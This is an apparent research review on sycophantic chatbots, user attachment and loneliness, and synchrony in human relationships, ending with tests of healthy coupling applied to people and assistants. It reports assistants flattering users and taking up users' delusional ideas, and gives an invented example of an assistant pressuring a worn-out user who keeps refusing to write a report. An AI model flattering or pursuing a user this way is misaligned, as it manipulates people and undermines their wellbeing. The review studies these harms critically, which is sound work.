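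Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew less with the neutral version. The researchers reset the chat after every conversation, so the assistant couldn't have carried over anything it learned about them. The change must have come from the participants, who may have learned what to tell the assistant or become used to its manner.

Kirk and colleagues found the opposite: perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on their 100-point scale. The two trials differed in several ways that could explain this. Half of Kirk's participants debated policy instead of discussing their lives, and their measure of perceived understanding also included feeling connected to the AI. So it is unclear whether people generally feel more understood by an assistant the longer they use it.

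### Choosing the flatterer

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

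Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these choices reflect first impressions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, early ratings overstated how much more engaging people would find a warm model a month later. A developer who trains a model on quick preferences would therefore make it warmer than users would choose after longer experience. We don't know how far this applies to flattery, because nobody repeated the choice after three weeks of use.

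*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and their comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation as support. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. That figure comes from counting relevant words, so it doesn't estimate how many users are addicted.

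### Are heavy users lonely, or lonely people heavy users?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on heavy use. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants could talk for longer, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

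People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and socialised less with other people. They also scored higher on compulsive use that causes problems and on emotional dependence, a measure of distress at being apart from the chatbot and of feeling a need for it. These links remained after the researchers accounted for each person's earlier scores.

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, also reported that voice and conversation type affected these outcomes. In the revised abstract, the researchers say they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Only the link with time spent remains, and participants chose how much time to spend. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang cautioned against concluding that more use necessarily harms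 people and noted that the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Loneliness alone could produce such a link. If 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people but only 10% of the rest become heavy users, then 63% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 22% of light users, even if the assistant changes nobody. Accounting for loneliness at the start of a trial removes only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

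*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this explanation in a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it, and people who gave that reason reported lower well-being. This association was stronger among those who used Character.AI intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of the conversations may matter more than their length.

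Isolated people were only slightly more likely than others to seek companionship from a chatbot. Social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of time using the product together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main use. Loneliness is different from having a small network, and the survey treated it as part of well-being, so it may explain more. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether low well-being came before or after the companionship.

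Assistants may also relieve loneliness. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by De Freitas and colleagues that reports this effect, and another that links companion chatbots to fewer suicidal thoughts among students. Heffner and colleagues found that people were happier after short conversations with GPT-4 than after writing in a journal. Fang's participants were slightly less lonely on average after four weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so the season or a holiday could have caused the drop.

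Talking to a chatbot can make a lonely person feel better for an hour without making them any less lonely by the end of the month. That hour gives them a good reason to return the next evening, and it may be worth having for someone with nobody else to talk to. But if a chatbot's companionship made up for missing friends, having few friends should have mattered less to the well-being of people who used chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this.

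### An assistant that could not drift

The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim measure how users respond to the assistant, but not how the assistant adapts to them. The researchers fixed the assistant's manner, so they can attribute the differences between groups to the assistant. Kirk and colleagues chose the steering vector partly because users can't easily override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend, the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points.

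The assistants still responded to what each person wrote, and half of Kirk's participants used a model that stored information about them. But a user's growing attachment could not make the assistant warmer or more likely to agree from one week to the next, so the trials had no mutual drift to measure.

An ordinary assistant can adapt to its user, but it isn't clear whether this would strengthen attachment. The assistant might settle at the moderate warmth that people found most appealing, or become warmer than that and put them off. A trial could test this by giving some people an assistant that adapts to them and others one that stays the same, then comparing how attached each group becomes over several months.

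## When is close coupling between two people healthy?

Close coupling between two people is healthy when it helps both of them calm down and leaves each able to manage alone. The strength of the coupling is a poor guide to whether it is healthy, because partners who upset each other can be as closely coupled as partners who soothe each other. In infants, moderate coupling seems to go with better outcomes than very loose or very tight coupling, and so does quick recovery when mother and baby fall out of sync. Nobody has established how much coupling is too much for adults.

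### Soothing and escalation

Synchrony is coordination in time between two people's behaviour, physiology or emotion, as when friends walk in step or colleagues' hearts race at the same moment. Co-regulation is a narrower idea, in which two people keep each other's emotions within a manageable range. For example, when a baby cries, her father picks her up and talks softly, she quietens, and his tension falls too. Co-regulation fails when each person's distress raises the other's, as in an escalating quarrel.

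A simple model shows how little may separate the two outcomes. Let x and y stand for how upset two people are, with zero as each person's normal calm. Every minute, each keeps a fraction s of their own upset and takes on a fraction c of the other's:

x' = sx + cy

y' = sy + cx

If they start out equally upset, each person's upset is multiplied by s + c every minute, where s is the share of their own upset they keep and c is the share of the other's they take on. Suppose each keeps 70% of their own upset. If each also takes on 20% of the other's, the factor is 0.9, and after ten minutes they are about a third as upset as when they began. If each takes on 40%, the factor is 1.1, and after ten minutes they are 2.6 times as upset.

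The second pair would also calm down if each person recovered faster alone. With s at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the factor falls back to 0.9. A pair can therefore tolerate more coupling when each person regulates their own emotions better. Real people are less predictable, and some become calmer in response to another person's distress, which these equations leave out.

### What a synchrony score measures

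Researchers usually measure synchrony with a lagged correlation, which compares one person's state at one moment with the other person's a little later. Infant researchers call this kind of coupling contingency. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a study of 132 mothers and babies in which researchers rated faces, voices, gaze and head position second by second. Each partner's behaviour predicted the other's next behaviour, so they seemed to influence each other.

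The choice of lag matters a great deal. Suppose Anna's arousal over eight seconds is 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 3, 5, 3. The table shows three possible partners.

| Partner | Partner's arousal | Correlation at the same second | Correlation one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In phase with Anna | 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 3, 5, 3 | +1 | 0 |
| In anti-phase | 5, 3, 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 3 | −1 | 0 |
| One second behind | 3, 1, 3, 5, 3, 1, 3, 5 | 0 | +1 |

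All three partners are perfectly coordinated with Anna, but a researcher who compared the two people in each pair only within the same second would find no synchrony in the last pair. Anti-phase patterns, in which one person rises as the other falls, are easy to mistake for a lack of rapport. Yet the first synchrony anyone described was anti-phase. Koole and Tschacher's *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (2016) recounts how the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens hung two pendulum clocks from one beam in the seventeenth century and saw them settle into exactly opposite swings.

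A correlation also doesn't show whether things are getting better or worse. The correlation between two people's arousal is +1 if both levels rise from 4 to 8 in equal steps, as they might in a quarrel, and also if both fall from 8 to 4 in equal steps, as they might in a reconciliation.

Some similarity between two people arises without either influencing the other. Two strangers who are stiff at the start of a conversation and relax later will look synchronised even if neither notices the other. Researchers can check for this by comparing real pairs with artificial pairs made from different conversations. Koole and Tschacher describe an early psychotherapy study that did this with randomly composed videos.

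### Rapport and psychotherapy

Moving in time with someone can make people like them more. *A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Gifford, Marmelat and Beadle, 2021) describes experiments at Cornell University in which an experimenter tapped a finger either in or out of time with students. Students whose tapping was more closely synchronized with the experimenter's liked the experimenter more. This held for 74 of the students even after the researchers accounted for how much they had liked the experimenter beforehand. In another experiment, 40 students tapped along with an experimenter who later dropped some pencils. Those who had tapped in time picked up more of the pencils if they had been tapping to music, but not if they had been tapping to a metronome.

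More recent work has used virtual reality, which lets researchers check that they have produced synchrony. *New horizons in human bonds* (Tourunen, Tschacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people drummed with a virtual partner. Drumming in synchrony made them like the partner more. When the partner appeared to belong to another ethnic group, synchrony also increased trust and reduced prejudice toward that group.

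A stronger bond is not always good. In *Exploring the "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*, Ayache, Connor and colleagues (2021) cite research in which coordination increased aggression among football supporters and compliance with destructive orders.

The study of physiological synchrony began in psychotherapy in the 1950s, when researchers noticed that the heart rates of psychiatrists and their patients often rose and fell together. They took this as a possible sign of rapport. Koole and Tschacher propose that synchrony helps build a good working relationship between therapist and patient, which therapists call the alliance, and that the alliance gradually helps patients become better at regulating their emotions.

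A stronger alliance between therapist and patient is associated with better therapy outcomes. Across 190 studies, the average correlation was 0.275, so alliance accounts for about 7% of the variation in outcome. The correlation is nearly as high (0.25) when patients or therapists rate the alliance in the first few sessions, so it isn't only a result of patients speaking well of their therapist after therapy has worked.

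Even if Koole and Tschacher are right, the effect of synchrony on outcomes could be very small. If synchrony correlates with alliance at 0.3, an invented figure, and affects the outcome only through alliance, which correlates with outcome at 0.275, then its own correlation with the outcome is 0.3 × 0.275, or about 0.08. A study would need over a thousand patients to detect a correlation that small reliably, so the field's mixed results are unsurprising. *An individual-specific understanding of how synchrony becomes curative*, a plan for a new study, lists null and negative findings alongside positive ones and criticises the assumption that more synchrony is always better.

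Who follows whom may matter more than the total amount of coupling. Tourunen and colleagues describe a study that used skin conductance to measure patients' and therapists' arousal. The bond between them was stronger and patients were less distressed in sessions where the therapist's arousal changed in a similar way after the patient's did.

### The middle of the range in infancy

The best evidence that coupling can be too tight comes from studies of babies. Psychologists assess a one-year-old's attachment with the Strange Situation, in which the mother leaves the room and returns. Secure infants seek her out when she returns and recover quickly. Avoidant infants keep away from her, resistant infants cling but stay angry and inconsolable, and disorganised infants show confused or contradictory behaviour.

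In 2001 Joseph Jaffe and colleagues published a study of 88 four-month-olds exchanging sounds with their mothers and with a stranger. They measured how closely baby and adult coordinated the timing of their sounds and silences. Science News' *Babies may thrive on wordless conversation* reports that babies with moderate coordination were the most at ease socially and emotionally at age one, while those with the loosest or tightest coordination had more problems. Jaffe and colleagues interpreted very loose coordination as withdrawal and very tight coordination as vigilance, in which mother and baby monitor each other closely because the interaction feels uncertain.

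The ideal amount of coordination also depended on the partner and the outcome. Babies who coordinated tightly with a stranger in a laboratory did particularly well on intelligence tests at age one, perhaps because they were curious about someone new.

Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues (2010) tested the idea on more kinds of behaviour in *The origins of 12-month attachment*. They filmed mothers playing face to face with their four-month-olds, coded gaze, facial expression, touch and posture every second, and assessed the attachment of 84 infants at one year. They also measured self-contingency, which is how well a person's behaviour predicts what that person does next.

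The results only partly supported the mid-range idea. Across three comparisons between secure and insecure pairs, 20 of 108 tests were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance. Infants who later became resistant followed changes in their mothers' facial engagement more closely than secure infants did, but responded less to their touch. Mothers of infants who later became disorganised followed their babies' engagement and touch less closely than mothers of secure infants did. The resistant infants' response to their mothers' faces was the only difference in these two groups where one partner followed the other more closely than in secure pairs. The study is therefore better evidence that coupling can be uneven or too weak than that it can be too strong.

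Other studies also favor moderate coordination, but they disagree about the extremes. Hane, Feldstein and Dernetz recorded 35 mothers and found that the most sensitive ones moderately coordinated their speech with their babies' sounds. In Jaffe's study, the avoidant infants came from the loosely coordinated pairs, but earlier work reviewed by Beebe and colleagues found that mothers of avoidant infants were unusually responsive to changes in the baby's face. Jaffe's study measured voices and the earlier work measured faces, so the results could both be right.

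This disagreement matters because a study that groups all insecure infants together can miss the pattern. Suppose coupling is 0.3 in secure pairs, 0.1 in avoidant pairs and 0.5 in resistant pairs. With equal numbers of avoidant and resistant pairs, the insecure average is also 0.3, so the study finds no difference between secure and insecure pairs. Beebe and colleagues could compare resistant and disorganised infants separately, but only 5% of their sample was avoidant, too few to test.

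As they get older, babies seem to start preferring responses that don't match their own movements exactly. In experiments that Beebe and colleagues describe, mother and baby sat side by side with a barrier between them and could see each other only in a mirror. For the first two or three months, babies preferred to watch their own reflection, which moved exactly as they did, but after that they preferred their mother's.

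### Mismatch and repair

Edward Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn found in 1989 that ordinary mothers and babies spent only a small proportion of their time in coordinated states, even though pairs became more coordinated as the baby got older. They suggested describing an interaction by how the pair moves between coordinated and miscoordinated states instead of by its overall level of coordination.

According to Tronick, babies learn to manage distress through small mismatches with their mothers that are then repaired. For example, a mother may misread a look or keep playing when her baby wants a rest. Each mismatch is mildly stressful, but the stress ends when either of them adjusts. Over thousands of repetitions, the baby experiences distress that passes and learns ways of managing it. The baby would miss this practice if the mother never misread a signal, but would have to cope alone if she never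 recovered from a mismatch.

*From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* (Müller, Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the speed of repair predicts attachment. The researchers observed 58 mothers with babies aged three to eight months. Of the mothers, 22 had an anxiety disorder. Each mother played with her baby for two minutes, then kept her face still and did not respond for two minutes, then played again. In the second round of play, the researchers timed how long each pair took to share a positive moment, such as the mother smiling while the baby looked at her.

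Pairs that took longer to achieve the repair were more likely to have an insecure infant at 12 to 24 months. At any given moment before the repair, a pair whose infant later became insecure was 48% less likely to achieve it than other pairs. If that chance stayed constant, such a pair would take nearly twice as long on average. Among 39 children the team saw again at age five or six, those who had been insecure also had a larger response of cortisol, a stress hormone, during free play.

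The mother's anxiety disorder separately predicted insecure attachment. The study can't show that slow repair causes insecure attachment, because a baby who is hard to soothe might both delay the repair and behave differently in the Strange Situation. The researchers also measured recovery from a long break they had created, which may differ from recovery after small everyday misunderstandings.

### Does synchrony weaken self-regulation?

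Adults already know how to calm themselves, so the question for them is whether close coupling interferes with that ability. In *Interpersonal synchrony feels good but impedes self-regulation of affect*, Galbusera, Finn and colleagues (2019) asked 66 adults to improvise movements with a stranger for five minutes, without touching, as if holding a wordless conversation. The researchers used cameras to track 11 segments of each person's body and averaged the lagged correlations between the two people's movements. They also measured how well each person's own limbs moved together.

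Participants rated their mood and their control over their emotions before and after interacting. Those in more synchronised pairs reported more positive emotion afterwards (standardised coefficient 0.31) and more difficulty controlling their emotions (0.23). For the second measure, participants rated whether they felt overwhelmed or in control at that moment. Synchrony did not predict a broader score for difficulties in regulating emotion, which also covered awareness and acceptance of feelings. Galbusera and colleagues suggest that people rely partly on the interaction to regulate their emotions and so feel less able to do it themselves.

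This is an appealing explanation, but the evidence for it is fragile. Both coefficients come from a model that also included the synchrony within each person's body, and the two kinds of synchrony were closely related, with a correlation of 0.83. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what synchrony between people predicts without that adjustment:

Difficulty controlling emotions: 0.23 − 0.18 × 0.83 ≈ 0.08

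Positive emotion: 0.31 − 0.45 × 0.83 ≈ −0.06

The estimate uses −0.18 and −0.45 as the coefficients for synchrony within the body, and assumes that people's scores before the task were unrelated to their synchrony. On these figures, people in the more synchronised pairs felt almost no worse at controlling their emotions, and no happier, than people in the less synchronised pairs. The trade-off appears only among people whose own bodies were equally coordinated.

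The study also had no control condition, so it can't show that synchrony caused the difficulty, and because it tested only for a straight-line relationship, it can't identify a point at which synchrony becomes excessive. The idea that too much coupling weakens self-regulation is still plausible. It would matter in the simple model above, because a pair whose members recover more slowly can tolerate less coupling.

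### Couples whose stress rises together

Unhappy couples can be more closely coupled than happy ones. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential study from the early 1980s in which Robert Levenson and John Gottman recorded couples' physiology during a disagreement and found more synchrony in dissatisfied couples than in satisfied ones. Each partner's alarm may have set off the other's, or both may have been reacting to the same painful subject.

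Studies of cortisol point the same way. Gifford and colleagues describe 19 couples in which the partners' rises in cortisol after waking were more synchronised if they reported more strain and disagreement in the marriage. In a study of 43 couples who discussed a marital problem, people with a more stressed partner had higher cortisol afterwards, and still did four hours later. An important limitation of the second study is that it links one partner's stress to the other's cortisol level, which is not quite the same as the two partners' levels rising and falling together.

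Two samples of older couples, 85 in one and 77 in the other, are the exception. They gave saliva five to seven times a day for a week, and their cortisol was more synchronised after they reported a positive interaction. In an experiment with 22 couples, women received a painful stimulus while their partner held their hand. The more closely the couple's brain activity was coupled, the more the woman's pain eased.

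Synchrony alone is therefore weak evidence of the state of a relationship, partly because the body's signals are ambiguous. Danyluck and colleagues point out that a faster heartbeat can come from fear, joy, mental effort or heat. Two people whose hearts speed up together could be frightened of each other or delighted to be together.

### Friends who go over the same problem

Co-rumination can bring people closer and also make them feel worse. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes the psychologist Amanda Rose, who described it in 2002 as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship". Friends who co-ruminate return to the same problem, speculate about it, dwell on how bad it feels and encourage each other to continue. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who discuss every aspect of a girl's fight with her boyfriend and everything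 it might mean.

Adolescents who co-ruminate tend to have closer friendships, and the friendships grow closer over time. They also have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and co-rumination predicts later symptoms as well as current ones. Some studies reviewed in *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* found that co-rumination and friendship quality each increased the other. If so, talking about problems strengthens the friendship, which makes it easier to talk about them again.

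Support can have opposite effects in different pairs. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* compared pairs of best friends. Support was associated with a relative increase in depressive symptoms over time in pairs that had relatively many symptoms, and with a relative decrease in pairs that had fewer. Co-rumination is one possible explanation, but researchers had apparently not tested whether it is more common in the more depressed pairs.

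Co-rumination, or talking at length about problems, isn't always harmful. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, it weakened the association between the two in early adolescence. A socially anxious teenager may gain more from having a confidant than they lose by dwelling on a problem. The harm seems to depend on whether the conversation makes progress on the problem, which can't be measured by how often friends discuss their troubles.

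### Moving in and out of step

If tight and loose coupling can both be helpful, being able to switch between them may be what is healthy. Gordon, Tomashin and Mayo (2025) develop this idea in *A Theory of Flexible Multimodal Synchrony*, which proposes that every situation pulls people both toward synchrony and toward acting separately. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs need to move together, but if one trips, the other should stay upright. Each person's character and their relationship affect how strongly they respond to these pulls.

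*Embodiment of intersubjective time* (Laroche, Berardi and Brangier, 2014) contrasts Huygens's clocks, which stay locked once they have synchronised, with groups of brain cells that synchronise briefly and then separate. The cells tend both to coordinate and to return to their own rhythms, a condition called metastability. This allows new patterns to form when circumstances change. On the flexible theory, a healthy pair of people should behave more like the cells than the clocks.

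An average synchrony score doesn't show whether a pair moves in and out of synchrony. One pair's synchrony might stay at 0.5 for a whole conversation, while another's alternates between 0.9 when they plan together and 0.1 when each is thinking. Both would average 0.5. Gordon and colleagues reanalysed earlier data with a measure of flexibility and found that it improved their predictions of social cohesion. In a new movement game, they also showed that individual differences changed how context affected the results of synchrony.

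These are early demonstrations, and researchers can use the theory to describe any result as adaptive if they decide after the fact whether a situation called for synchrony or separation. Gordon and colleagues propose ways to standardise how situations are described, which would let researchers commit to a prediction before they measure the pair.

### Why there is no cut-off

The studies differ too much in their methods to give a common threshold. Ayache and colleagues began with 1,213 articles on coordination and kept only the 19 that measured spontaneous movement between adult strangers. Even among these, the methods and scores differed so much that they found it hard to form a coherent picture. The delay that studies of coordination allow between one person's movement and the other's has ranged from 0.04 to 4 seconds.

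Measures of repair can also disagree. Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, note that some researchers count how often a pair moves from mismatch to match, while others measure how long the average mismatch lasts. A pair that rarely falls out of step, but recovers quickly when it does, would score poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

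"Moderate" therefore only means near the middle of a particular sample on a particular measure. The average correlation between bodies in Galbusera and colleagues' experiment was 0.09, and nobody can say whether that would count as moderate on Jaffe's measure of vocal timing. Konrad, Gerloff and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, think it is important for social life to get both into and out of synchrony, but conclude that researchers have yet to define what level clinicians should aim for in treatment.

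### Five tests of healthy coupling

The evidence supports using five tests to compare similar pairs or track changes in one pair over time, but not to set a threshold that a pair must meet.

1. Moderate strength. Each person's state should help predict the other's while leaving room for that person's own rhythm. This test has the most direct support, but nearly all of it comes from infants.

2. Repair after mismatch. The pair should sometimes fall out of step and then recover, and the time to recovery is more informative than the number of mismatches. A pair that never disagrees does not pass automatically, because one partner may be anxiously tracking the other.

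3. Freedom to disengage. Either person should be able to look away, change the subject or leave without the other pursuing them. Beebe and colleagues saw the opposite in pairs whose infants later became resistant, which they call "chase and dodge": the mother moved in as the baby turned away, and the baby turned away as she moved in. For adults, the case for this test is still mainly theoretical.

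4. Intact self-regulation. Each person should recover from an upset alone about as well as before the two became close. Testing this means observing them apart, ideally over months. Galbusera and colleagues' questionnaire, which people filled in straight after five minutes with a stranger, is only a first step.

5. A direction that calms. Distress should fall after the two have been together. Shared misery should not count as success, and in *Effectiveness of an Attachment-Based Intervention Program in Promoting Emotion Regulation and Attachment* the researchers left moments when mother and baby were both negative out of their total for matching. Who leads does not settle the matter, since patients felt less distressed when the therapist's arousal followed their own. The timescale matters more. Friends who co-ruminate may feel closer that evening and have more symptoms of depression months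 later, so a check at the end of the conversation is too early.

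## Do those tests apply to a person and an assistant?

Three of the five tests of healthy coupling apply to a person and an assistant with little change: whether the user can still manage alone, whether the pair can repair a misunderstanding, and whether the user is free to stop. The tests of moderate strength and calming direction need restating, because an assistant has no bodily arousal for the user to soothe. Mutual adaptation can also be useful, as when two partners develop a shared shorthand, but the models tested so far have mostly been bad at developing one with people.

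The argument for applying the tests to a person and an assistant has three premises, each only partly true: people bring the same social habits to assistants as to each other, the harm in human pairs comes from the pattern of coupling, and the same pattern occurs between a person and an assistant. If all three were fully true, the signs that separate healthy from harmful human pairs should work for this pair too.

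### Social habits toward a machine

The classic evidence for social habits toward computers comes from the 1990s, when Clifford Nass and colleagues had 20 people take a lesson from a computer that then praised its own teaching. People who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5, as if they no longer had to be polite. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, and that the effect will disappear for chatbots too.

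Those tests may not apply to assistants, which routinely call themselves "I" and sometimes mention feelings. The computer in both experiments did neither. Heyselaar also acknowledges that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite in both rooms. Both groups' scores were about as generous as those of the polite group in the original study, which fits that explanation.

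Users copy ChatGPT's language about as much as people copy each other's, which is more direct evidence that social habits carry over to assistants. But people also adjust to what they think their partner is. Wu and Cai cite research in which people spoke more slowly to a voice assistant than to a person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically involved one session with a machine that followed fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about months of use with an assistant that adapts.

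### Is the pattern what does the harm?

A pattern of coupling may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. The pattern is also hard to identify. Lettieri (2026), in *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction*, explains that two people's brain activity can be aligned while their emotions or stress levels differ. Brain, bodily and movement synchrony are often only weakly related to each other, and the effects of bodily synchrony are small and vary between studies. So even if researchers had found a safe level of coupling measured from heartbeats, they couldn't convert it into a safe level for text.

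This objection only slightly weakens the tests that look at outcomes, because someone who can no longer calm down alone has a problem whether or not the coupling caused it. It is more serious for the test of moderate strength, which relies on the coupling score itself.

### Does the same pattern occur?

An assistant can seem closely attuned to one user while writing much the same thing to everyone. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, studied this in pairs of GPT-5 models that described abstract figures to each other. They built artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different conversations about the same figure, which removed any shared history. About 98% of the models' turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs. Among people, about one turn in five contained shared wording in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial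 pairs.

Wang and colleagues did not test people talking with models. But Chen and colleagues found some similarity specific to each conversation in real ChatGPT chats, so not all of the similarity is generic. The evidence is stronger for beliefs, since the assistants in the delusion logs took up ideas that came from particular users. The third premise therefore holds better for what an assistant says than for how well it seems to know the user.

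### A partner that does not tire

Even if all three premises were true, an assistant would still be an unusual partner. It has no pulse or stress hormones, which simplifies the earlier model of two upset people. As before, s is the share of their own upset that the user keeps and c is the share they take on from the other side. If the reply expresses g times the user's upset, then

x' = (s + cg)x

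With s at 0.7 and c at 0.4, a reply that fully mirrors the user's upset (g = 1) multiplies it by 1.1. A reply that mirrors half the upset (g = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.9, so the user calms down. A frightened friend may be unable to lower g, but a developer can train an assistant to do so.

Friends who co-ruminate can make each other depressed, but when a user ruminates with an assistant, only the user can suffer. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI and noted that it "will never get tired". A friend eventually wants to sleep or talk about something else, which limits how long the conversation can go on, whereas a user talking to an assistant has to set that limit alone.

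An assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can't build on past corrections, so the user may have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues described most assistants this way in early 2025. Memory profiles have since made that description less accurate, but they can preserve a misunderstanding as easily as a correction.

These differences change what each test should look for.

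| Test | Does it carry over? | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate strength | Needs restating | Replies take account of the user's situation without automatically adopting their conclusions |
| Repair | Yes, with one condition | The pair recovers from a misunderstanding without dropping a valid point |
| Freedom to disengage | Yes, for the user | The user can change the subject or stop, and the assistant does not pursue them |
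| Self-regulation | Yes | The user copes as well alone as before |
| Calming direction | Needs restating | The user's distress is lower the next day and over the following weeks |

The condition on repair is needed because an assistant that always gives in would end every disagreement at once and would get the healthiest possible score if only speed were measured.

Yao gives an invented example of failure on the third test. A user who has made a serious mistake at work says repeatedly that they are too tired to write a report about it. The assistant sympathises, but treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. It finally points out that the user is "still here, talking with me", and the user gives in. The assistant is acting like the mothers who moved closer as their babies turned away. It could be right about the report, so the test is about how it responds to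 a refusal, not the quality of its advice.

### Developing a shared shorthand

The clearest case of good mutual adaptation is convention formation. In a naming task, one partner repeatedly describes the same abstract figures so that the other can pick them out. Wang and colleagues give the example of "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", which soon becomes "the dinosaur". Both partners save effort and make fewer mistakes. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), which recruited 163 pairs of people, found that descriptions were shorter specifically for figures the pair had already discussed, so fatigue doesn't explain the shortening.

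People and models have trouble forming conventions together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, accuracy in pairs of people rose from 81% to 93% over five rounds with the same ten figures, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models went from 56% to 99% but still used 56 words per description. A person paired with GPT-5 began at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of around 30 words.

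The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to use brief comparisons such as "leaping dancer" and to shorten them over time. Its messages became as short as people's, but the mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people, so message length was not the main obstacle. The study suggests that people and models interpret the figures differently, so they may not understand each other's labels.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let partners discuss each description so they could repair misunderstandings. The partners matched 12 baskets in each of four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions and a person chose, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes changed a description that had already worked, or described the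 baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked for clarification at first and then seemed to give up.

That is a clear failure of repair, though Zeng and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly. Newer models may also do better.

Training can help a model shorten its descriptions over a game with a person. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Gemma 3 12B, produce several descriptions of the same image for a simulated listener, then trained it to prefer the shortest one the listener understood. In games with real people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. When the researchers rewarded only success, the descriptions grew 7% longer, and when they rewarded only brevity, listeners understood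 less. Because the person only listened, these games don't show that a model can also adopt a person's terms.

Instructions alone are less effective. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) gave models an explanation of conventions with examples, and every model except Claude was still significantly less consistent than people.

A shared vocabulary is not always a healthy sign. In a naming game, shorthand is useful because a wrong choice immediately reveals a misunderstanding, and the partners can then revise their terms. The "symbolic consciousness scaffolding" in the Stanford chat logs was also a private term, but nothing outside the conversation could show the user that it was meaningless.

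### A robot that sometimes insists

Research on human-robot teams shows why an assistant that adapts completely may be a poor partner. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. The researchers made each person's preferred bottle worth 10 points and the other worth 11.

Some participants had a robot that followed their preference, and others had one that always went for the better bottle. The remaining participants had a robot that estimated their adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's plan when they disagreed with it. Its calculations deducted up to 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement, so insisting on the better bottle was worthwhile only if the person gave way within about three steps. If the person kept pushing the other way,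 the robot lowered its estimate and followed them.

With the robot that followed, 15 of 17 people took the worse bottle in all three attempts. With the mutually adaptive robot, 12 of 16 took the better one at least once. People trusted the adaptive robot about as much as the one that followed, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest loss of trust. The robot that never gave way got the best results, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one.

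Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, make a similar point with simulated partners. Agents trained only with partners that never change learn to accept any convention, however poor. Sriraman and colleagues trained an agent with partners that could adapt to some conventions but not others, so it had to find out which ones each partner could adapt to. It outperformed existing methods.

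This suggests that an assistant should say when it disagrees, then yield if the user insists on something that is theirs to decide. It shouldn't yield on facts. The comparison also favors the machine, because the researchers had told the robot which bottle was better. An assistant often doesn't know what is best for its user, yet Yao's assistant was as sure about the report as the robot was about the bottle.

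### Whose preferences count?

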